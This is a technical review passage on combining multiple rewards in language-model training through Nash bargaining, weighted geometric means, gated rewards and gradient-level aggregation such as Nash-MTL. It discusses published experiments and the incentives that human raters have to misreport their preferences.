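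To connect this with bargaining, let a be the share of region 1. Reward 1's average rises in a straight line from d₁ at a = 0 to d₁ + Δ₁ at a = 1, so its gain over d₁ is aΔ₁. Reward 2's average is d₂ at a = 1, and its gain is (1 − a)Δ₂. With d₁ and d₂ as the disagreement point and q and 1 − q as the weights, the weighted Nash product is

(aΔ₁)^q × ((1 − a)Δ₂)^(1−q) = constant × a^q × (1 − a)^(1−q)

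Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives q/a = (1 − q)/(1 − a), and hence a = q.

The algebra is correct, but the label explains little. The gains Δ₁ and Δ₂ drop out, so the answer is q even if one gain is a hundred times the other. Any process that divides its outputs in the ratio q to 1 − q would fit the same description. The disagreement point is also odd, because it sets each reward to its average on the outputs that the other reward scores highest.

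The product also compares only mixtures of the two regions, so it leaves out any compromise between them. Suppose X and Y have the same rewards as before, but Z now scores 0.6 on both rewards, which is better than the average from an even mix of X and Y. If q is 0.5 and the model starts with equal probabilities for X and Y, the bracket for Z stays below 1 in every round (about 0.98 when Z is rare). The probability of Z slowly shrinks toward zero, and both rewards end with an average of 0.5 when 0.6 was possible.

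This happens because selection depends on exp(r) and not on r itself. The bracket in the update is exactly the derivative, with respect to p(x), of

q log Z₁ + (1 − q) log Z₂

This is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product, with the average values of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) as utilities and a disagreement point of zero. The process settles only where moving probability between outputs can no longer raise this product. It therefore follows a weighted Nash rule even without separated regions, but for utilities that exaggerate high scores. The average of exp(r) is 1.86 for the even mix and 1.82 for Z.

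Falahati and colleagues observed the same lack of compromise in a small GPT-2 model retrained with two target lengths. The model kept writing responses of varied lengths and did not settle on a length between the targets. In simulations with two-dimensional data, the outputs merged into a compromise only when the two targets were close.

They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds with a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. Selecting for either reward alone reduced performance on the other. Alternating evenly between the two kept both competitive and preserved more varied wording, with about 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. This is good evidence that using both rewards prevents overfitting to one. The experiment can't show whether multiplying rewards helps, because it had no weighted sum or response-level product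 for comparison.

### Reaching Nash welfare through weighted sums

Nash welfare is harder to maximise than a sum because the value of one response depends on how well the groups do on all the other responses. Zhong and colleagues describe methods of this kind as computationally heavy and leave training a full language model to future work. The earlier formula for marginal values simplifies the problem because it applies to averages as well as to single scores. A small training step on the logarithm of Nash welfare is therefore a step on a weighted sum in which group m has weight 1/V_m.

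With 70% X and 30% Y in the original example, the average rewards for groups 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.3, so their weights are 1.43 and 3.33. The weighted reward is 3.33 for Y, 1.90 for Z and 1.43 for X, so training makes Y more common. As group 2's average rises, its weight falls, and at an even mix of X and Y both weights are 2.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, maximise a broader family of combinations, weighted p-norms, which approach the geometric mean as p goes to zero. They object that the existing non-linear method takes a lot of computation and needs retraining whenever the developer changes how rewards combine. Their algorithm instead solves a sequence of linear problems, each maximising a weighted sum of rewards, and they prove that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time. A practical version needs almost no further training once the developer has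 the best policy for each separate objective. They also extend the method to groups that attach different weights to the same objectives.

Finding the final weights and then training on that fixed weighted sum can fail, because several policies can maximise the sum and some may have poor Nash welfare. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows this for reinforcement learning from a fixed data set with several rewards, where the implicit weights under Nash welfare are again the reciprocals of the average returns. In the example, weights of 2 and 2 make X and Y equally good, so always writing X maximises the weighted sum even though its Nash product is 0.

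The difficulty disappears if training also penalises distance from the data. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, the penalised weighted sum has the same unique solution as the penalised Nash problem. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2 and a starting model that writes X, Y and Z equally often, both problems give a model that writes about 47% X, 47% Y and 6% Z. FairDICE learns the weights during training, using one extra parameter per reward, so the developer doesn't have to search for them.

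This equivalence limits how well policy-level Nash welfare can prevent single-dimension overfitting. A group's weight rises when its average reward falls, which makes it hard for training to sacrifice that group altogether. Once the weights have settled, though, each response's score is an ordinary weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so one group's high reward can offset another's zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated control problems, not language models. In one, an agent moved through a grid of four rooms with three goals, each giving only one of three rewards, a different one for each goal. Maximising the sum of the rewards led the agent to the nearest goal, while maximising Nash welfare spread its visits over all three. Jain's index, a fairness measure that equals 1 when all rewards are equal, rose from 0.500 to 0.996, while the total return fell only from 0.086 to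 0.082.

### The case for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of the worst-off group instead. Their data do not record who belongs to which group, so they infer the groups with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning comparisons to groups and refitting a reward model for each group.

They argue mostly against using a single reward. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons falls short of a group's best possible model by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The factor 1 − η is 0.9 for a group with a tenth of the population and 0.1 for one with nine tenths. In an experiment with film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model trained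 on a single reward wrote very positive reviews without regard to brevity.

These results support learning separate rewards, which Nash welfare also requires. Nash welfare and the max-min rule can lead to different choices when helping one group harms another. Suppose one policy gives a majority 0.9 and a minority 0.4, and another gives both 0.5. The Nash products are 0.36 and 0.25, so the first policy has higher Nash welfare, but the second is better under the max-min rule. Someone who thinks a minority should never lose a fifth of its reward for the majority's benefit will prefer the max-min rule. However, that rule lets a group that is hard to please control the outcome, since raising that group from 0.40 to 0.41 justifies any loss to the others that leaves them above 0.41.

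The max-min rule has one technical advantage in the model that Zhong and colleagues use, because adding the same C₀ to every group's reward can change which policy has the highest product but not which has the highest minimum. However, applying the rule requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons within each group are not enough to determine this. The same difficulty may have affected the predicted ratings of consensus statements.

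### When people misreport their preferences

All these methods assume that people report their preferences honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person can gain by lying under both MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Zhong and colleagues. The paper's example for the second method uses average welfare, but the same lie works with the Nash product.

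Two people judge responses by two features. Person 1 values only the first feature and person 2 only the second. Response G has features (0.5, 0.5) and response H has (0.75, 0). Person 1 prefers H and pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The products in the table use C₀ = 2, and the last column omits C₀.

| Person 1's report | Product for G | Product for H | Chosen | Person 1's true reward |
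| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 | 2.75 × 2.0 = 5.50 | G | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | 2.0 × 2.5 = 5.00 | 2.75 × 2.0 = 5.50 | H | 0.75 |

The lie succeeds for every positive C₀. It makes G look bad for person 1, and the product gives more weight to people who seem poorly served. In a more extreme example with average welfare, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one liar can reduce the result to almost nothing by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

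Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their guarantees to honest feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare for k people, or 20% for five. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that, with three or more possible winners, a deterministic rule nobody can manipulate must let one fixed voter decide.

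The proposed remedy takes the median of people's estimated weights on each feature, again with confidence sets. One person's exaggeration usually moves a median very little. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, and average welfare approaches the best possible as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that a policy can set the average of each feature independently of the others, which seems unlikely for text, where more detail usually means greater length. The method also maximises average welfare rather than the Nash product.

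Payments are another way to encourage honest reporting of preferences. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several clients with different preferences. They find that a client can usually gain by misreporting its preferences if the company simply maximises total welfare. To make honest reporting the best choice, they use a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which charges each client for the loss its report imposes on the others. Honest reporting remains approximately optimal when the reports contain errors.

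Such payments suit firms buying a service better than citizens in a public consultation. They also require values in a common unit that the company can add up and compare with money, while one attraction of the Nash product is that it needs no common unit. Lying is a smaller concern when the evaluators are fixed reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, because these models don't benefit from the result, though the people who label their training data may still have an interest in the result.

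## Weighted geometric means in search, ranking and style-transfer training

Nash welfare averages each score over prompts before multiplying, but several search, shopping and writing systems multiply the scores of each individual response. Their developers call the result a geometric mean or a gate, and most multiply only some of the scores and add the rest.

### Must-pass and optional scores

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, a language model that answers search queries on the Chinese platform RedNote by selecting evidence from posts and web pages and writing a single answer. In one example, a user asks about tumour-like bumps on the leaves of a succulent. An earlier version of the model correctly suggested anthracnose, a fungal disease, but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics, which do not work on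 fungi. It also gave sensible tips on watering and ventilation, but these did not make up for the wrong treatment.

Wu and colleagues therefore divide their evaluators into two kinds. Nine must-pass criteria cover failures that make an answer unusable. Four of them concern factual accuracy, three concern coherence and basic quality, and two concern format and length. The optional criteria include how useful the chosen evidence is, how much ground the answer covers and whether the main point comes first. Write s₁ to s_m for the must-pass scores and t₁ to t_n for the optional ones, all between 0 and 1. The reward is

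R = B × U

B = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

U = (w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

Experts choose the weights w, and δ is 0.01. Adding δ caps the marginal value of a must-pass score in log B at 1/(mδ), even when the score is zero.

This reward is a weighted Nash product in which U has weight 1 and each must-pass score has weight 1/m. If all nine criteria enter the formula separately, each has little influence, and adding more would weaken each one further. One complete failure among otherwise perfect scores lowers B to 0.60, two lower it to 0.36 and three to 0.21. An answer that fails one accuracy check and has U = 0.95 therefore gets 0.57, which is higher than the score of an answer that passes every must-pass criterion but has U = 0.55. The rule is still stricter than a plain average of the nine scores, which one failure would lower only to 0.89.

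Optional scores don't have this partial veto, because Wu and colleagues want the model to trade them off. A more thorough answer is usually longer, and both short and thorough answers can be good. Evaluator errors are another reason to use vetoes sparingly. On examples labelled by experts, the evaluator for invented claims was right 92% of the time, but the one for self-contradiction was right only 78%. A mistaken zero from the self-contradiction evaluator cuts an answer's reward by 40%, and would cut it by 99% without the ninth root.

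### The gate compared with a weighted sum

Wu and colleagues trained an open Qwen3 model from Alibaba with GRPO, using 16 answers per query and a pool of 500,000 logged searches. They also trained a version that combined the same scores in a weighted sum. The table gives average scores after training.

| Criterion | Before training | Weighted sum | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (must-pass) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
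| Basic quality (must-pass) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format (must-pass) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Understanding the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Concision and usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better on six of the seven. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum improving optional scores at the expense of must-pass ones. The final averages do not support this, since all three must-pass scores rose under the sum too. The gate's largest advantage is in the use of evidence, an optional score that is added to the reward. Perhaps a model that picks better evidence also passes more accuracy checks, so the gate indirectly encourages better use of evidence. Variation between training runs may also contribute.

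During training with the gate, richness improved only after the must-pass scores had risen and stabilised. The formula predicts this order, because a gain in U raises the reward by only B times that gain.

The evaluators that produced the table also supplied the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit them would score well in it. Human experts are a better check, and in blind comparisons on 1,000 queries they preferred the gated model's answers to those of the baselines they saw.

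RedNote also tested the gated model on live traffic. The share of sessions in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate of repeated searches fell by 2.81%. Because the control was the model before reinforcement learning, the test supports training on these rewards but gives no evidence that multiplying them works better than adding them.

### Measuring gains from the worst sample

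ByteDance uses *OneTrans-GSR* to arrange products, videos, livestreams and advertisements in a shopping feed. Reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases within 14 days. A score of zero has no clear meaning for these objectives, unlike for most of RedNote's must-pass criteria. For each request, the system samples 32 lists, rescales each objective from 0 for the worst list to 1 for the best, and applies a floor of 0.0001. The reward is the weighted geometric mean of the four rescaled scores.

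The lowest score in the group is thus each evaluator's disagreement point. Developers do not have to set a minimum acceptable score, but any score above the worst sample's then counts as acceptable.

Suppose a developer applies this to two groups of answers with scores for helpfulness and accuracy and gives both equal weight.

| Group | Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Geometric mean of raw scores | Geometric mean after rescaling |
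| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Detailed | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Accurate | Moderate | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Accurate | Brief | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Inaccurate | Detailed | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Inaccurate | Moderate | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate | Brief | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After rescaling, both groups get the same rewards and GRPO advantages, +1.41 for the moderate answer and −0.71 for the other two. In the accurate group, the detailed answer loses almost its entire reward because its accuracy is 0.02 below the moderate answer's. In the inaccurate group, training reinforces an answer with an accuracy of 0.08. GRPO would reinforce some answer from an inaccurate group under any rule, but rescaling makes a tiny difference in accuracy count as much as a large one.

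Large groups make the method less harsh. If four scores vary independently, about 12% of the lists in a group of 32 will be the worst on at least one score, compared with 68% in a group of four.

A relative standard suits a shopping feed fairly well, since a list that attracts few clicks is merely worse than others. For absolute rules, such as limits on how many items of one type may appear together, ByteDance's system can penalise or block an item while it builds the list, rather than relying on the product of rewards. A variant that handled business rules only in this way broke the content-type rules in 0.11% of cases, compared with 3.08% for one that relied on a separate reward for following them. Software can check such rules item by item, but checking the accuracy of a sentence is much harder.

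### Multiplying compared with adding

*OneTrans-GSR* compares the geometric mean with three other training methods. The clearest comparison with addition is GDPO, which standardises each reward separately and then adds them together. The figures show how much higher the reward model's estimated scores were for each method's lists than for those of ByteDance's previous system, so 0.30 means a score 30% higher.

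| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.068 | 0.012 | −0.040 |
| GRPO | 0.075 | 0.261 | 0.206 |
| GDPO | 0.149 | 0.252 | 0.105 |
| HERO | 0.077 | 0.249 | 0.131 |
| Geometric mean | 0.077 | 0.313 | 0.287 |

The geometric mean performed best on orders and sales value, but GDPO's gain in clicks was almost twice as large. ByteDance's developers warn that these results, which varied considerably from day to day, do not establish a statistically significant ranking of the methods. They add that the geometric mean guarantees neither an improvement on every objective nor a Pareto-optimal result. A product can rise while one of its factors falls if the others rise enough.

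Even the Nash product of these results does not clearly favour multiplication. With the previous system as the disagreement point, the product of the three gains is 0.0069 for the geometric mean and 0.0039 for GDPO. With the model before reinforcement learning as the disagreement point, it is 0.0009 for the geometric mean and 0.0028 for GDPO. The geometric mean falls behind in the second case because training on it barely raised clicks above their starting level.

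In a week-long live test, the complete system raised sales per user by 2.63% and repurchases by 2.03%. It replaced several parts of the old system at once, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of the geometric mean. In the same test, training on a single reward model produced an estimated gain of 33.7% in sales value and a real gain of 1.41% in sales per user. Training on three models, with a small penalty where they disagreed, produced an estimated gain of 28.7% and a real gain of 2.63%. Estimated gains can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order, which also weakens the comparison of aggregation rules.

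### Which responses each rule ranks highest

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, compare four rules on the same set of responses. Their model reads a conversation along with images of the person seeking support, reasons about both and writes a supportive reply. Five evaluators score its visual perception, its understanding of the emotion, its understanding of the situation, its support strategy and the final reply. The reward is

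R = (visual + emotion + situation) / 3 × strategy × reply

or zero if the response breaks the required format. The strategy and the reply are separate factors because understanding why someone is upset does not make up for an unhelpful answer. Ren and colleagues average the other three scores because multiplying all five could make training too sensitive to noise. The visual score is a good example. It is either 0 or 1, and its correlation with human ratings was the lowest of the five, 0.61 compared with 0.74 for the reply score. In a product of all five, this evaluator would have a full veto.

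To compare the rules, Ren and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 369 prompts and kept the 1,829 with a valid format. For each rule, they then took the 457 highest-ranked responses. They counted a response as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score fell in the bottom quarter of the whole set.

| Rule | Critical failures | Average strategy score | Average reply score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
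| Average of five scores | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean of five scores | 0.0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Lowest of five scores | 0.0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Gate | 0.0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

Averaging let through 11 critical failures, while the other rules let through none. The geometric mean and the lowest-score rule had slightly lower average scores for strategy and reply, probably in part because the visual evaluator's veto removed some otherwise good responses. The gate had the highest averages, as expected of a rule that gives strategy and reply more influence.

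Ren and colleagues compared how the four rules rank finished responses; they did not train a separate model under each rule. The comparison also pools responses to different prompts. The benefit was much smaller within the groups that GRPO would compare, where a critical failure received the highest advantage for 14.9% of prompts under the average and 11.1% under the gate.

Ren and colleagues trained one version without the gate. Its replies matched the reference replies less closely on a measure of empathy, with an error of 0.406 compared with 0.364 for the full system. On five other automatic measures, the two versions differed by less than one point.

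### Exponents that respond to losses

Changing the weights in a sum does not always produce a compromise. *C-MORAL* argues that competing properties of molecules usually have a trade-off curve that bends inward, so a weighted sum favours one end of the curve. Suppose three molecules score (1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 1) on two properties. No choice of weights makes a sum rank the second molecule first. A product with equal weights does rank it first, with 0.25 compared with 0.10 for the others.

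A product can still favour one objective over another. Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite text in a new style while preserving its meaning. One of their data sets has 11 styles, including Shakespeare and English tweets. The reward for a rewrite is

R = style^α × meaning^β × fluency^γ

The model writes several versions of each text. The version with the highest reward becomes the preferred example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one. Training makes the preferred versions more likely, and the improved model then produces examples for the next round.

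A preferred version can score lower than the rejected one on a single objective, which Liu and May call a reversed score. Suppose the first rewrite scores 0.95 for style and 0.6 for meaning, the second scores 0.5 and 0.8, and both score 0.8 for fluency. With all exponents at 1, the rewards are 0.456 and 0.320, so the first rewrite is preferred even though it preserves less of the meaning. If this happens in many pairs, the model gets worse at preserving meaning. Raising β, the exponent on meaning, to 3 changes the rewards to 0.164 and 0.205, so the second rewrite is preferred and the reversed score is for style instead.

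Liu and May therefore count the reversed scores before each round and set the exponents, which are whole numbers up to a fixed limit, in three steps:

1. With β and γ at 1, they choose the smallest α that gives style fewer reversed scores than meaning or fluency.
2. They raise β as far as possible while meaning still has more reversed scores than style.
3. They raise γ as far as possible while fluency still has more reversed scores than either of the others.

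The counts adapt to the data, but the procedure also contains a judgement about importance. Style comes first, meaning second and fluency last.

The model trained with equal exponents had a slightly higher overall score than the one trained with adjusted exponents, but its ability to preserve meaning declined severely. Only fluency declined with adjusted exponents, and the decline was slight. The higher overall score is unsurprising because Liu and May calculate it as the unweighted product, which the equal-exponent model was trained to maximise. Their result is direct evidence that multiplying scores does not by itself prevent one of them from falling during training.

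The adjustment helped little on a second data set, where the model only had to make text more formal or more informal, because good rewrites with balanced scores were easy to find. *SAW* reports a similar result for weighted sums in a tool-calling task, where three ways of weighting the rewards led to similar final scores because both rewards were already close to their maximum.

### More weight for people who are hard to satisfy

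When evaluators represent people, the right weights may differ from one request to the next. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that plans trips for groups of travellers with conflicting wishes. Its method, DECOMPR, calculates each traveller's weight from the request before scoring any plan. It then combines the travellers' satisfaction scores in a weighted sum, so it is not Nash aggregation.

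The weights draw on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the rival to Nash's solution. In principle, Zheng and colleagues would compare each traveller's satisfaction with the shared trip and with an ideal trip alone, and give more weight to those who sacrifice more. Producing all these plans would be expensive, so they estimate how difficult each traveller is to satisfy. The difficulty dᵢ rises with strict constraints, softer preferences and conflicts with other travellers, and the weight is

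wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / (exp(d₁/τ) + … + exp(d_n/τ))

A larger τ makes the weights more equal. In the paper's example, three travellers have difficulties of 5, 1 and 3. With τ = 2, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 gets a reward of 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. A geometric mean with the same weights would give 0.51, so most of the drop from 0.72 comes from the weights.

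The choice between adding and multiplying matters more for the easy-going traveller, who has a weight of 0.09. A plan that satisfies the other two completely and this traveller not at all gets a weighted sum of 0.91, which beats a plan that scores 0.85 for everyone. With a floor of 0.01, the first plan's weighted geometric mean would be 0.66, and the second plan would rank higher.

Zheng and colleagues fix the weights in advance because language models are inconsistent when they weigh several people's interests at once. In one test, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5. A score change like this can easily reverse which of two plans GRPO reinforces. The risk is greatest when some travellers are much more satisfied than others, because shifting weight between them then changes the total most.

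The DECOMPR experiments trained a Qwen3 model with GRPO on 6,000 requests and tested it on 650 others. DECOMPR raised the benchmark's measure of group utility from 6.17 to 7.07 and its fairness measure from 48.1 to 49.8. A reward from a single overall judgement raised utility to 6.50 but lowered fairness to 46.4. Besides using weights, DECOMPR scores each traveller separately and checks facts with software. The training experiments did not include the same individual scores with equal weights or multiplied together, so we cannot tell how much the weights contributed. The weights also create an incentive to exaggerate, because a traveller who lists more strict requirements receives more weight.

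## Bargaining between gradients during training

Nash's rule can also combine gradients, the directions in which to change a model's parameters to raise each score. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) treat each training step as a bargaining problem in which the objectives are the players and the solution is a single change to the parameters. They developed this method, Nash-MTL, for multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, and tested it on images, molecules and simulated robots. Other researchers have since tried it on language models, where it has often failed to prevent one reward from falling.

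### An agreement on each update

Let Δ be a proposed change to all the parameters. The gradient gᵢ lists how fast reward i rises as each parameter increases. For a small step, reward i rises by about gᵢ·Δ, the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Navon and colleagues use this as party i's utility, though they write it for losses that should fall. The parties can choose any Δ up to a fixed length. If they fail to agree, the model stays as it is and every party gets zero. The Nash solution therefore maximises

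log(g₁·Δ) + log(g₂·Δ) + … + log(g_K·Δ)

among updates that raise every reward.

Bargaining over gradients avoids two difficulties with multiplying the scores of responses. First, the set of possible utilities is convex, because the average of two permitted updates is also a permitted update, so Nash's theorem applies. Second, the disagreement point is a real state, the current model, and adding a constant to a reward does not affect it because the reward's gradient stays the same.

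A longer update in the same direction raises every reward further, so the best Δ has the maximum length. The derivative of the objective with respect to Δ is

g₁/(g₁·Δ) + g₂/(g₂·Δ) + … + g_K/(g_K·Δ)

At the best update this must point in the same direction as Δ, since otherwise turning Δ slightly would increase the product. Δ is thus a weighted sum of the gradients, α₁g₁ + … + α_K g_K, and αᵢ is proportional to 1/(gᵢ·Δ), the marginal value of a gain under equal weights. Only the direction matters for now, so we can choose the scale that makes αᵢ exactly 1/(gᵢ·Δ). Substituting the weighted sum for Δ gives

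αᵢ × (α₁ gᵢ·g₁ + α₂ gᵢ·g₂ + … + α_K gᵢ·g_K) = 1 for every i

The bracket is row i of the matrix of dot products between gradients, multiplied by the weights. Nash-MTL solves these K equations approximately at each step and then updates the model.

### Large, small and opposed gradients

Suppose two gradients are orthogonal, so their dot product is zero, and have lengths 10 and 1. The equations become α₁ × 100α₁ = 1 and α₂ × α₂ = 1, so the weights are 0.1 and 1. These weights scale each gradient to length one, so the update moves equally far in both directions. Adding the raw gradients would move ten times as far in the first direction as in the second.

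| Update, scaled to the same length | Gain in reward 1 | Gain in reward 2 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of raw gradients | 14.07 | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| Nash-MTL | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose two rewards have perpendicular gradients, and reward 1's gradient is ten times as long as reward 2's. Compared with a step of the same length along the sum of the gradients, the Nash-MTL step increases reward 1 by 29% less and reward 2 by about seven times as much, to first order. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its gradient by ten, so Nash-MTL divides its weight by ten and the update does not change.

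With only two objectives, the method amounts to scaling both gradients to length one and adding them, whatever the angle between them. With three or more, the angles also affect the relative weights. For example, if three gradients have length one, the first two have a dot product of 0.8, and the third is orthogonal to both, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The first two weights are lower because a step along either gradient also improves the other objective. If their dot product is −0.8 instead, their weights rise to 2.24 each because the two gradients partly cancel.

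The weights in Nash-MTL depend on the gradients, not on how well the model already does. An accuracy reward of 0.2 gets no more weight than one of 0.9 if the gradients are the same. Under Nash welfare, by contrast, a low average reward gets a high weight. Each step of Nash-MTL is also a new bargaining problem that starts from the current model, so an objective gets no extra weight to make up for earlier losses.

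### Independent gradients and the cost of computing them

Navon and colleagues assume that the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that no gradient is a weighted sum of the others. This ensures that some update raises every reward and only one set of weights produces the chosen update. The assumption fails if, for example, two objectives are identical. Navon and colleagues do not require it at a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no small step can improve every objective.

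Under this assumption, and with smooth losses and small enough steps, they prove that no loss rises at any step and that the losses converge to their values at a Pareto stationary point. If the losses are convex, the final point is Pareto optimal. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proves convergence without linear independence. It also reports that training becomes much smoother when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. This is plausible because the unscaled update has length √K however small the gradients are, whereas an average of the gradients shrinks as the model approaches a good solution.

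The method is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every objective, each of which requires its own backward pass through the network. In a test with ten simulated robot tasks, Nash-MTL took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training on all tasks together. Recalculating the weights only every 100 steps reduced this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate from 91% to 87%. Ordinary joint training succeeded 49% of the time, and training a separate model for each task succeeded 90% of the time.

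Navon and colleagues also tested the method on three prediction problems. The table shows how much worse a shared network performed, on average, than separate networks, so lower is better.

| Problem | Sum of losses | Sum of log losses | Nash-MTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven properties of molecules | 177.6% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Three tasks on indoor images | 5.6% | 4.4% | −4.0% |
| Two tasks on street images | 22.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% |

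Adding the logarithms of the losses corrects for differences in their scale but ignores the angles between gradients, and it needs only one backward pass. It achieved 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum on the molecules but only 12% on the indoor images, so the share of the benefit that comes from correcting for scale differed greatly between the two tasks.

### Nine ways to combine objectives in language models

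Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL and eight other methods on language models. Five of the nine, including the equally weighted linear sum, combine rewards, and the other four combine gradients. The study covers six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but the full comparison uses only the small models. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and nearly all come from simple rules instead of learned reward models, whose errors would have added noise.

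On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the three rewards are pass-or-fail. Accuracy requires a correct final answer. Clarity requires a marked answer and visible steps, such as two numbered items. Conciseness requires a response shorter than the average of all responses so far in training. This reward gets harder to earn as shorter responses lower the average.

Lu and Jiang define cross-objective interference by two conditions. First, an objective must fall from its peak by more than the usual noise between evaluations and by more than 15% of the range it covered during training. Second, at least one other objective must improve after that peak. Interference can therefore occur even when an objective ends far above its starting value. They chose the 15% threshold after seeing that training on accuracy alone produced drops of at most 11% of the range, while training on all three rewards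 produced drops of between 23% and 45%.

They trained three small models with each of the nine methods and a tenth of their own, using REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO and GRPO that does not limit the size of each update. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of the 19 cases were on two Qwen2.5 models, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one not, while on Qwen3-1.7B only the linear sum interfered.

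A separate experiment shows that combining the rewards caused most of the fall. Averaged over three runs on the base Qwen2.5 model, training on accuracy alone ended at 53.5%, which was 5.9 percentage points below the peak, and training on the linear sum ended at 35.9%, which was 14.1 points below. Some drop is inevitable, since the peak is the best of many evaluations on only 100 test problems. Responses averaged 989 tokens before training, 505 after training on accuracy and 113 after training on the sum.

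The problem also appeared outside mathematics. With the linear sum, the share of short programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage score fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Accuracy also fell on several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but on Qwen3-8B it rose along with the other rewards. Conciseness was one of the rewards in every case, so the study is mainly evidence about one easy reward that favors shorter responses.

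### How Nash-MTL performed

Nash-MTL interfered on both Qwen2.5 models, where accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak, but not on Qwen3-1.7B. The paper plots these single runs without listing exact values. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 48% before training and ended between 38% and 46% under Nash-MTL and all but one of the other methods. Nash-MTL interfered on the same two models when Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO.

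Exact figures, averaged over three runs, are available for IFEval, a set of instructions for which software can check compliance. Here "helpfulness" is only a word count, capped at 150, so it conflicts directly with conciseness. The last column is the product of the three averages.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.45 |
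| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.41 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.48 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.52 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

GradNorm rescales the gradients to even out the speed of learning, and MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The smooth Tchebycheff method gives more weight to rewards that are far from their best value, so it is related to the max-min rule. Training with this method ended in single-token responses.

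Nash-MTL's helpfulness varied far more between runs than the linear sum's, with a standard deviation of 0.307 compared with 0.032. Nash-MTL's product of final rewards is lower than the linear sum's, but with this much variation the difference may be due to chance. Maximising the product of gains at every step does not maximise the product of the final rewards. A high product is also not always desirable. MGDA has the highest product in the table because the models trained with it wrote at least 150 words almost every time, but they followed fewer instructions than those trained with the linear sum.

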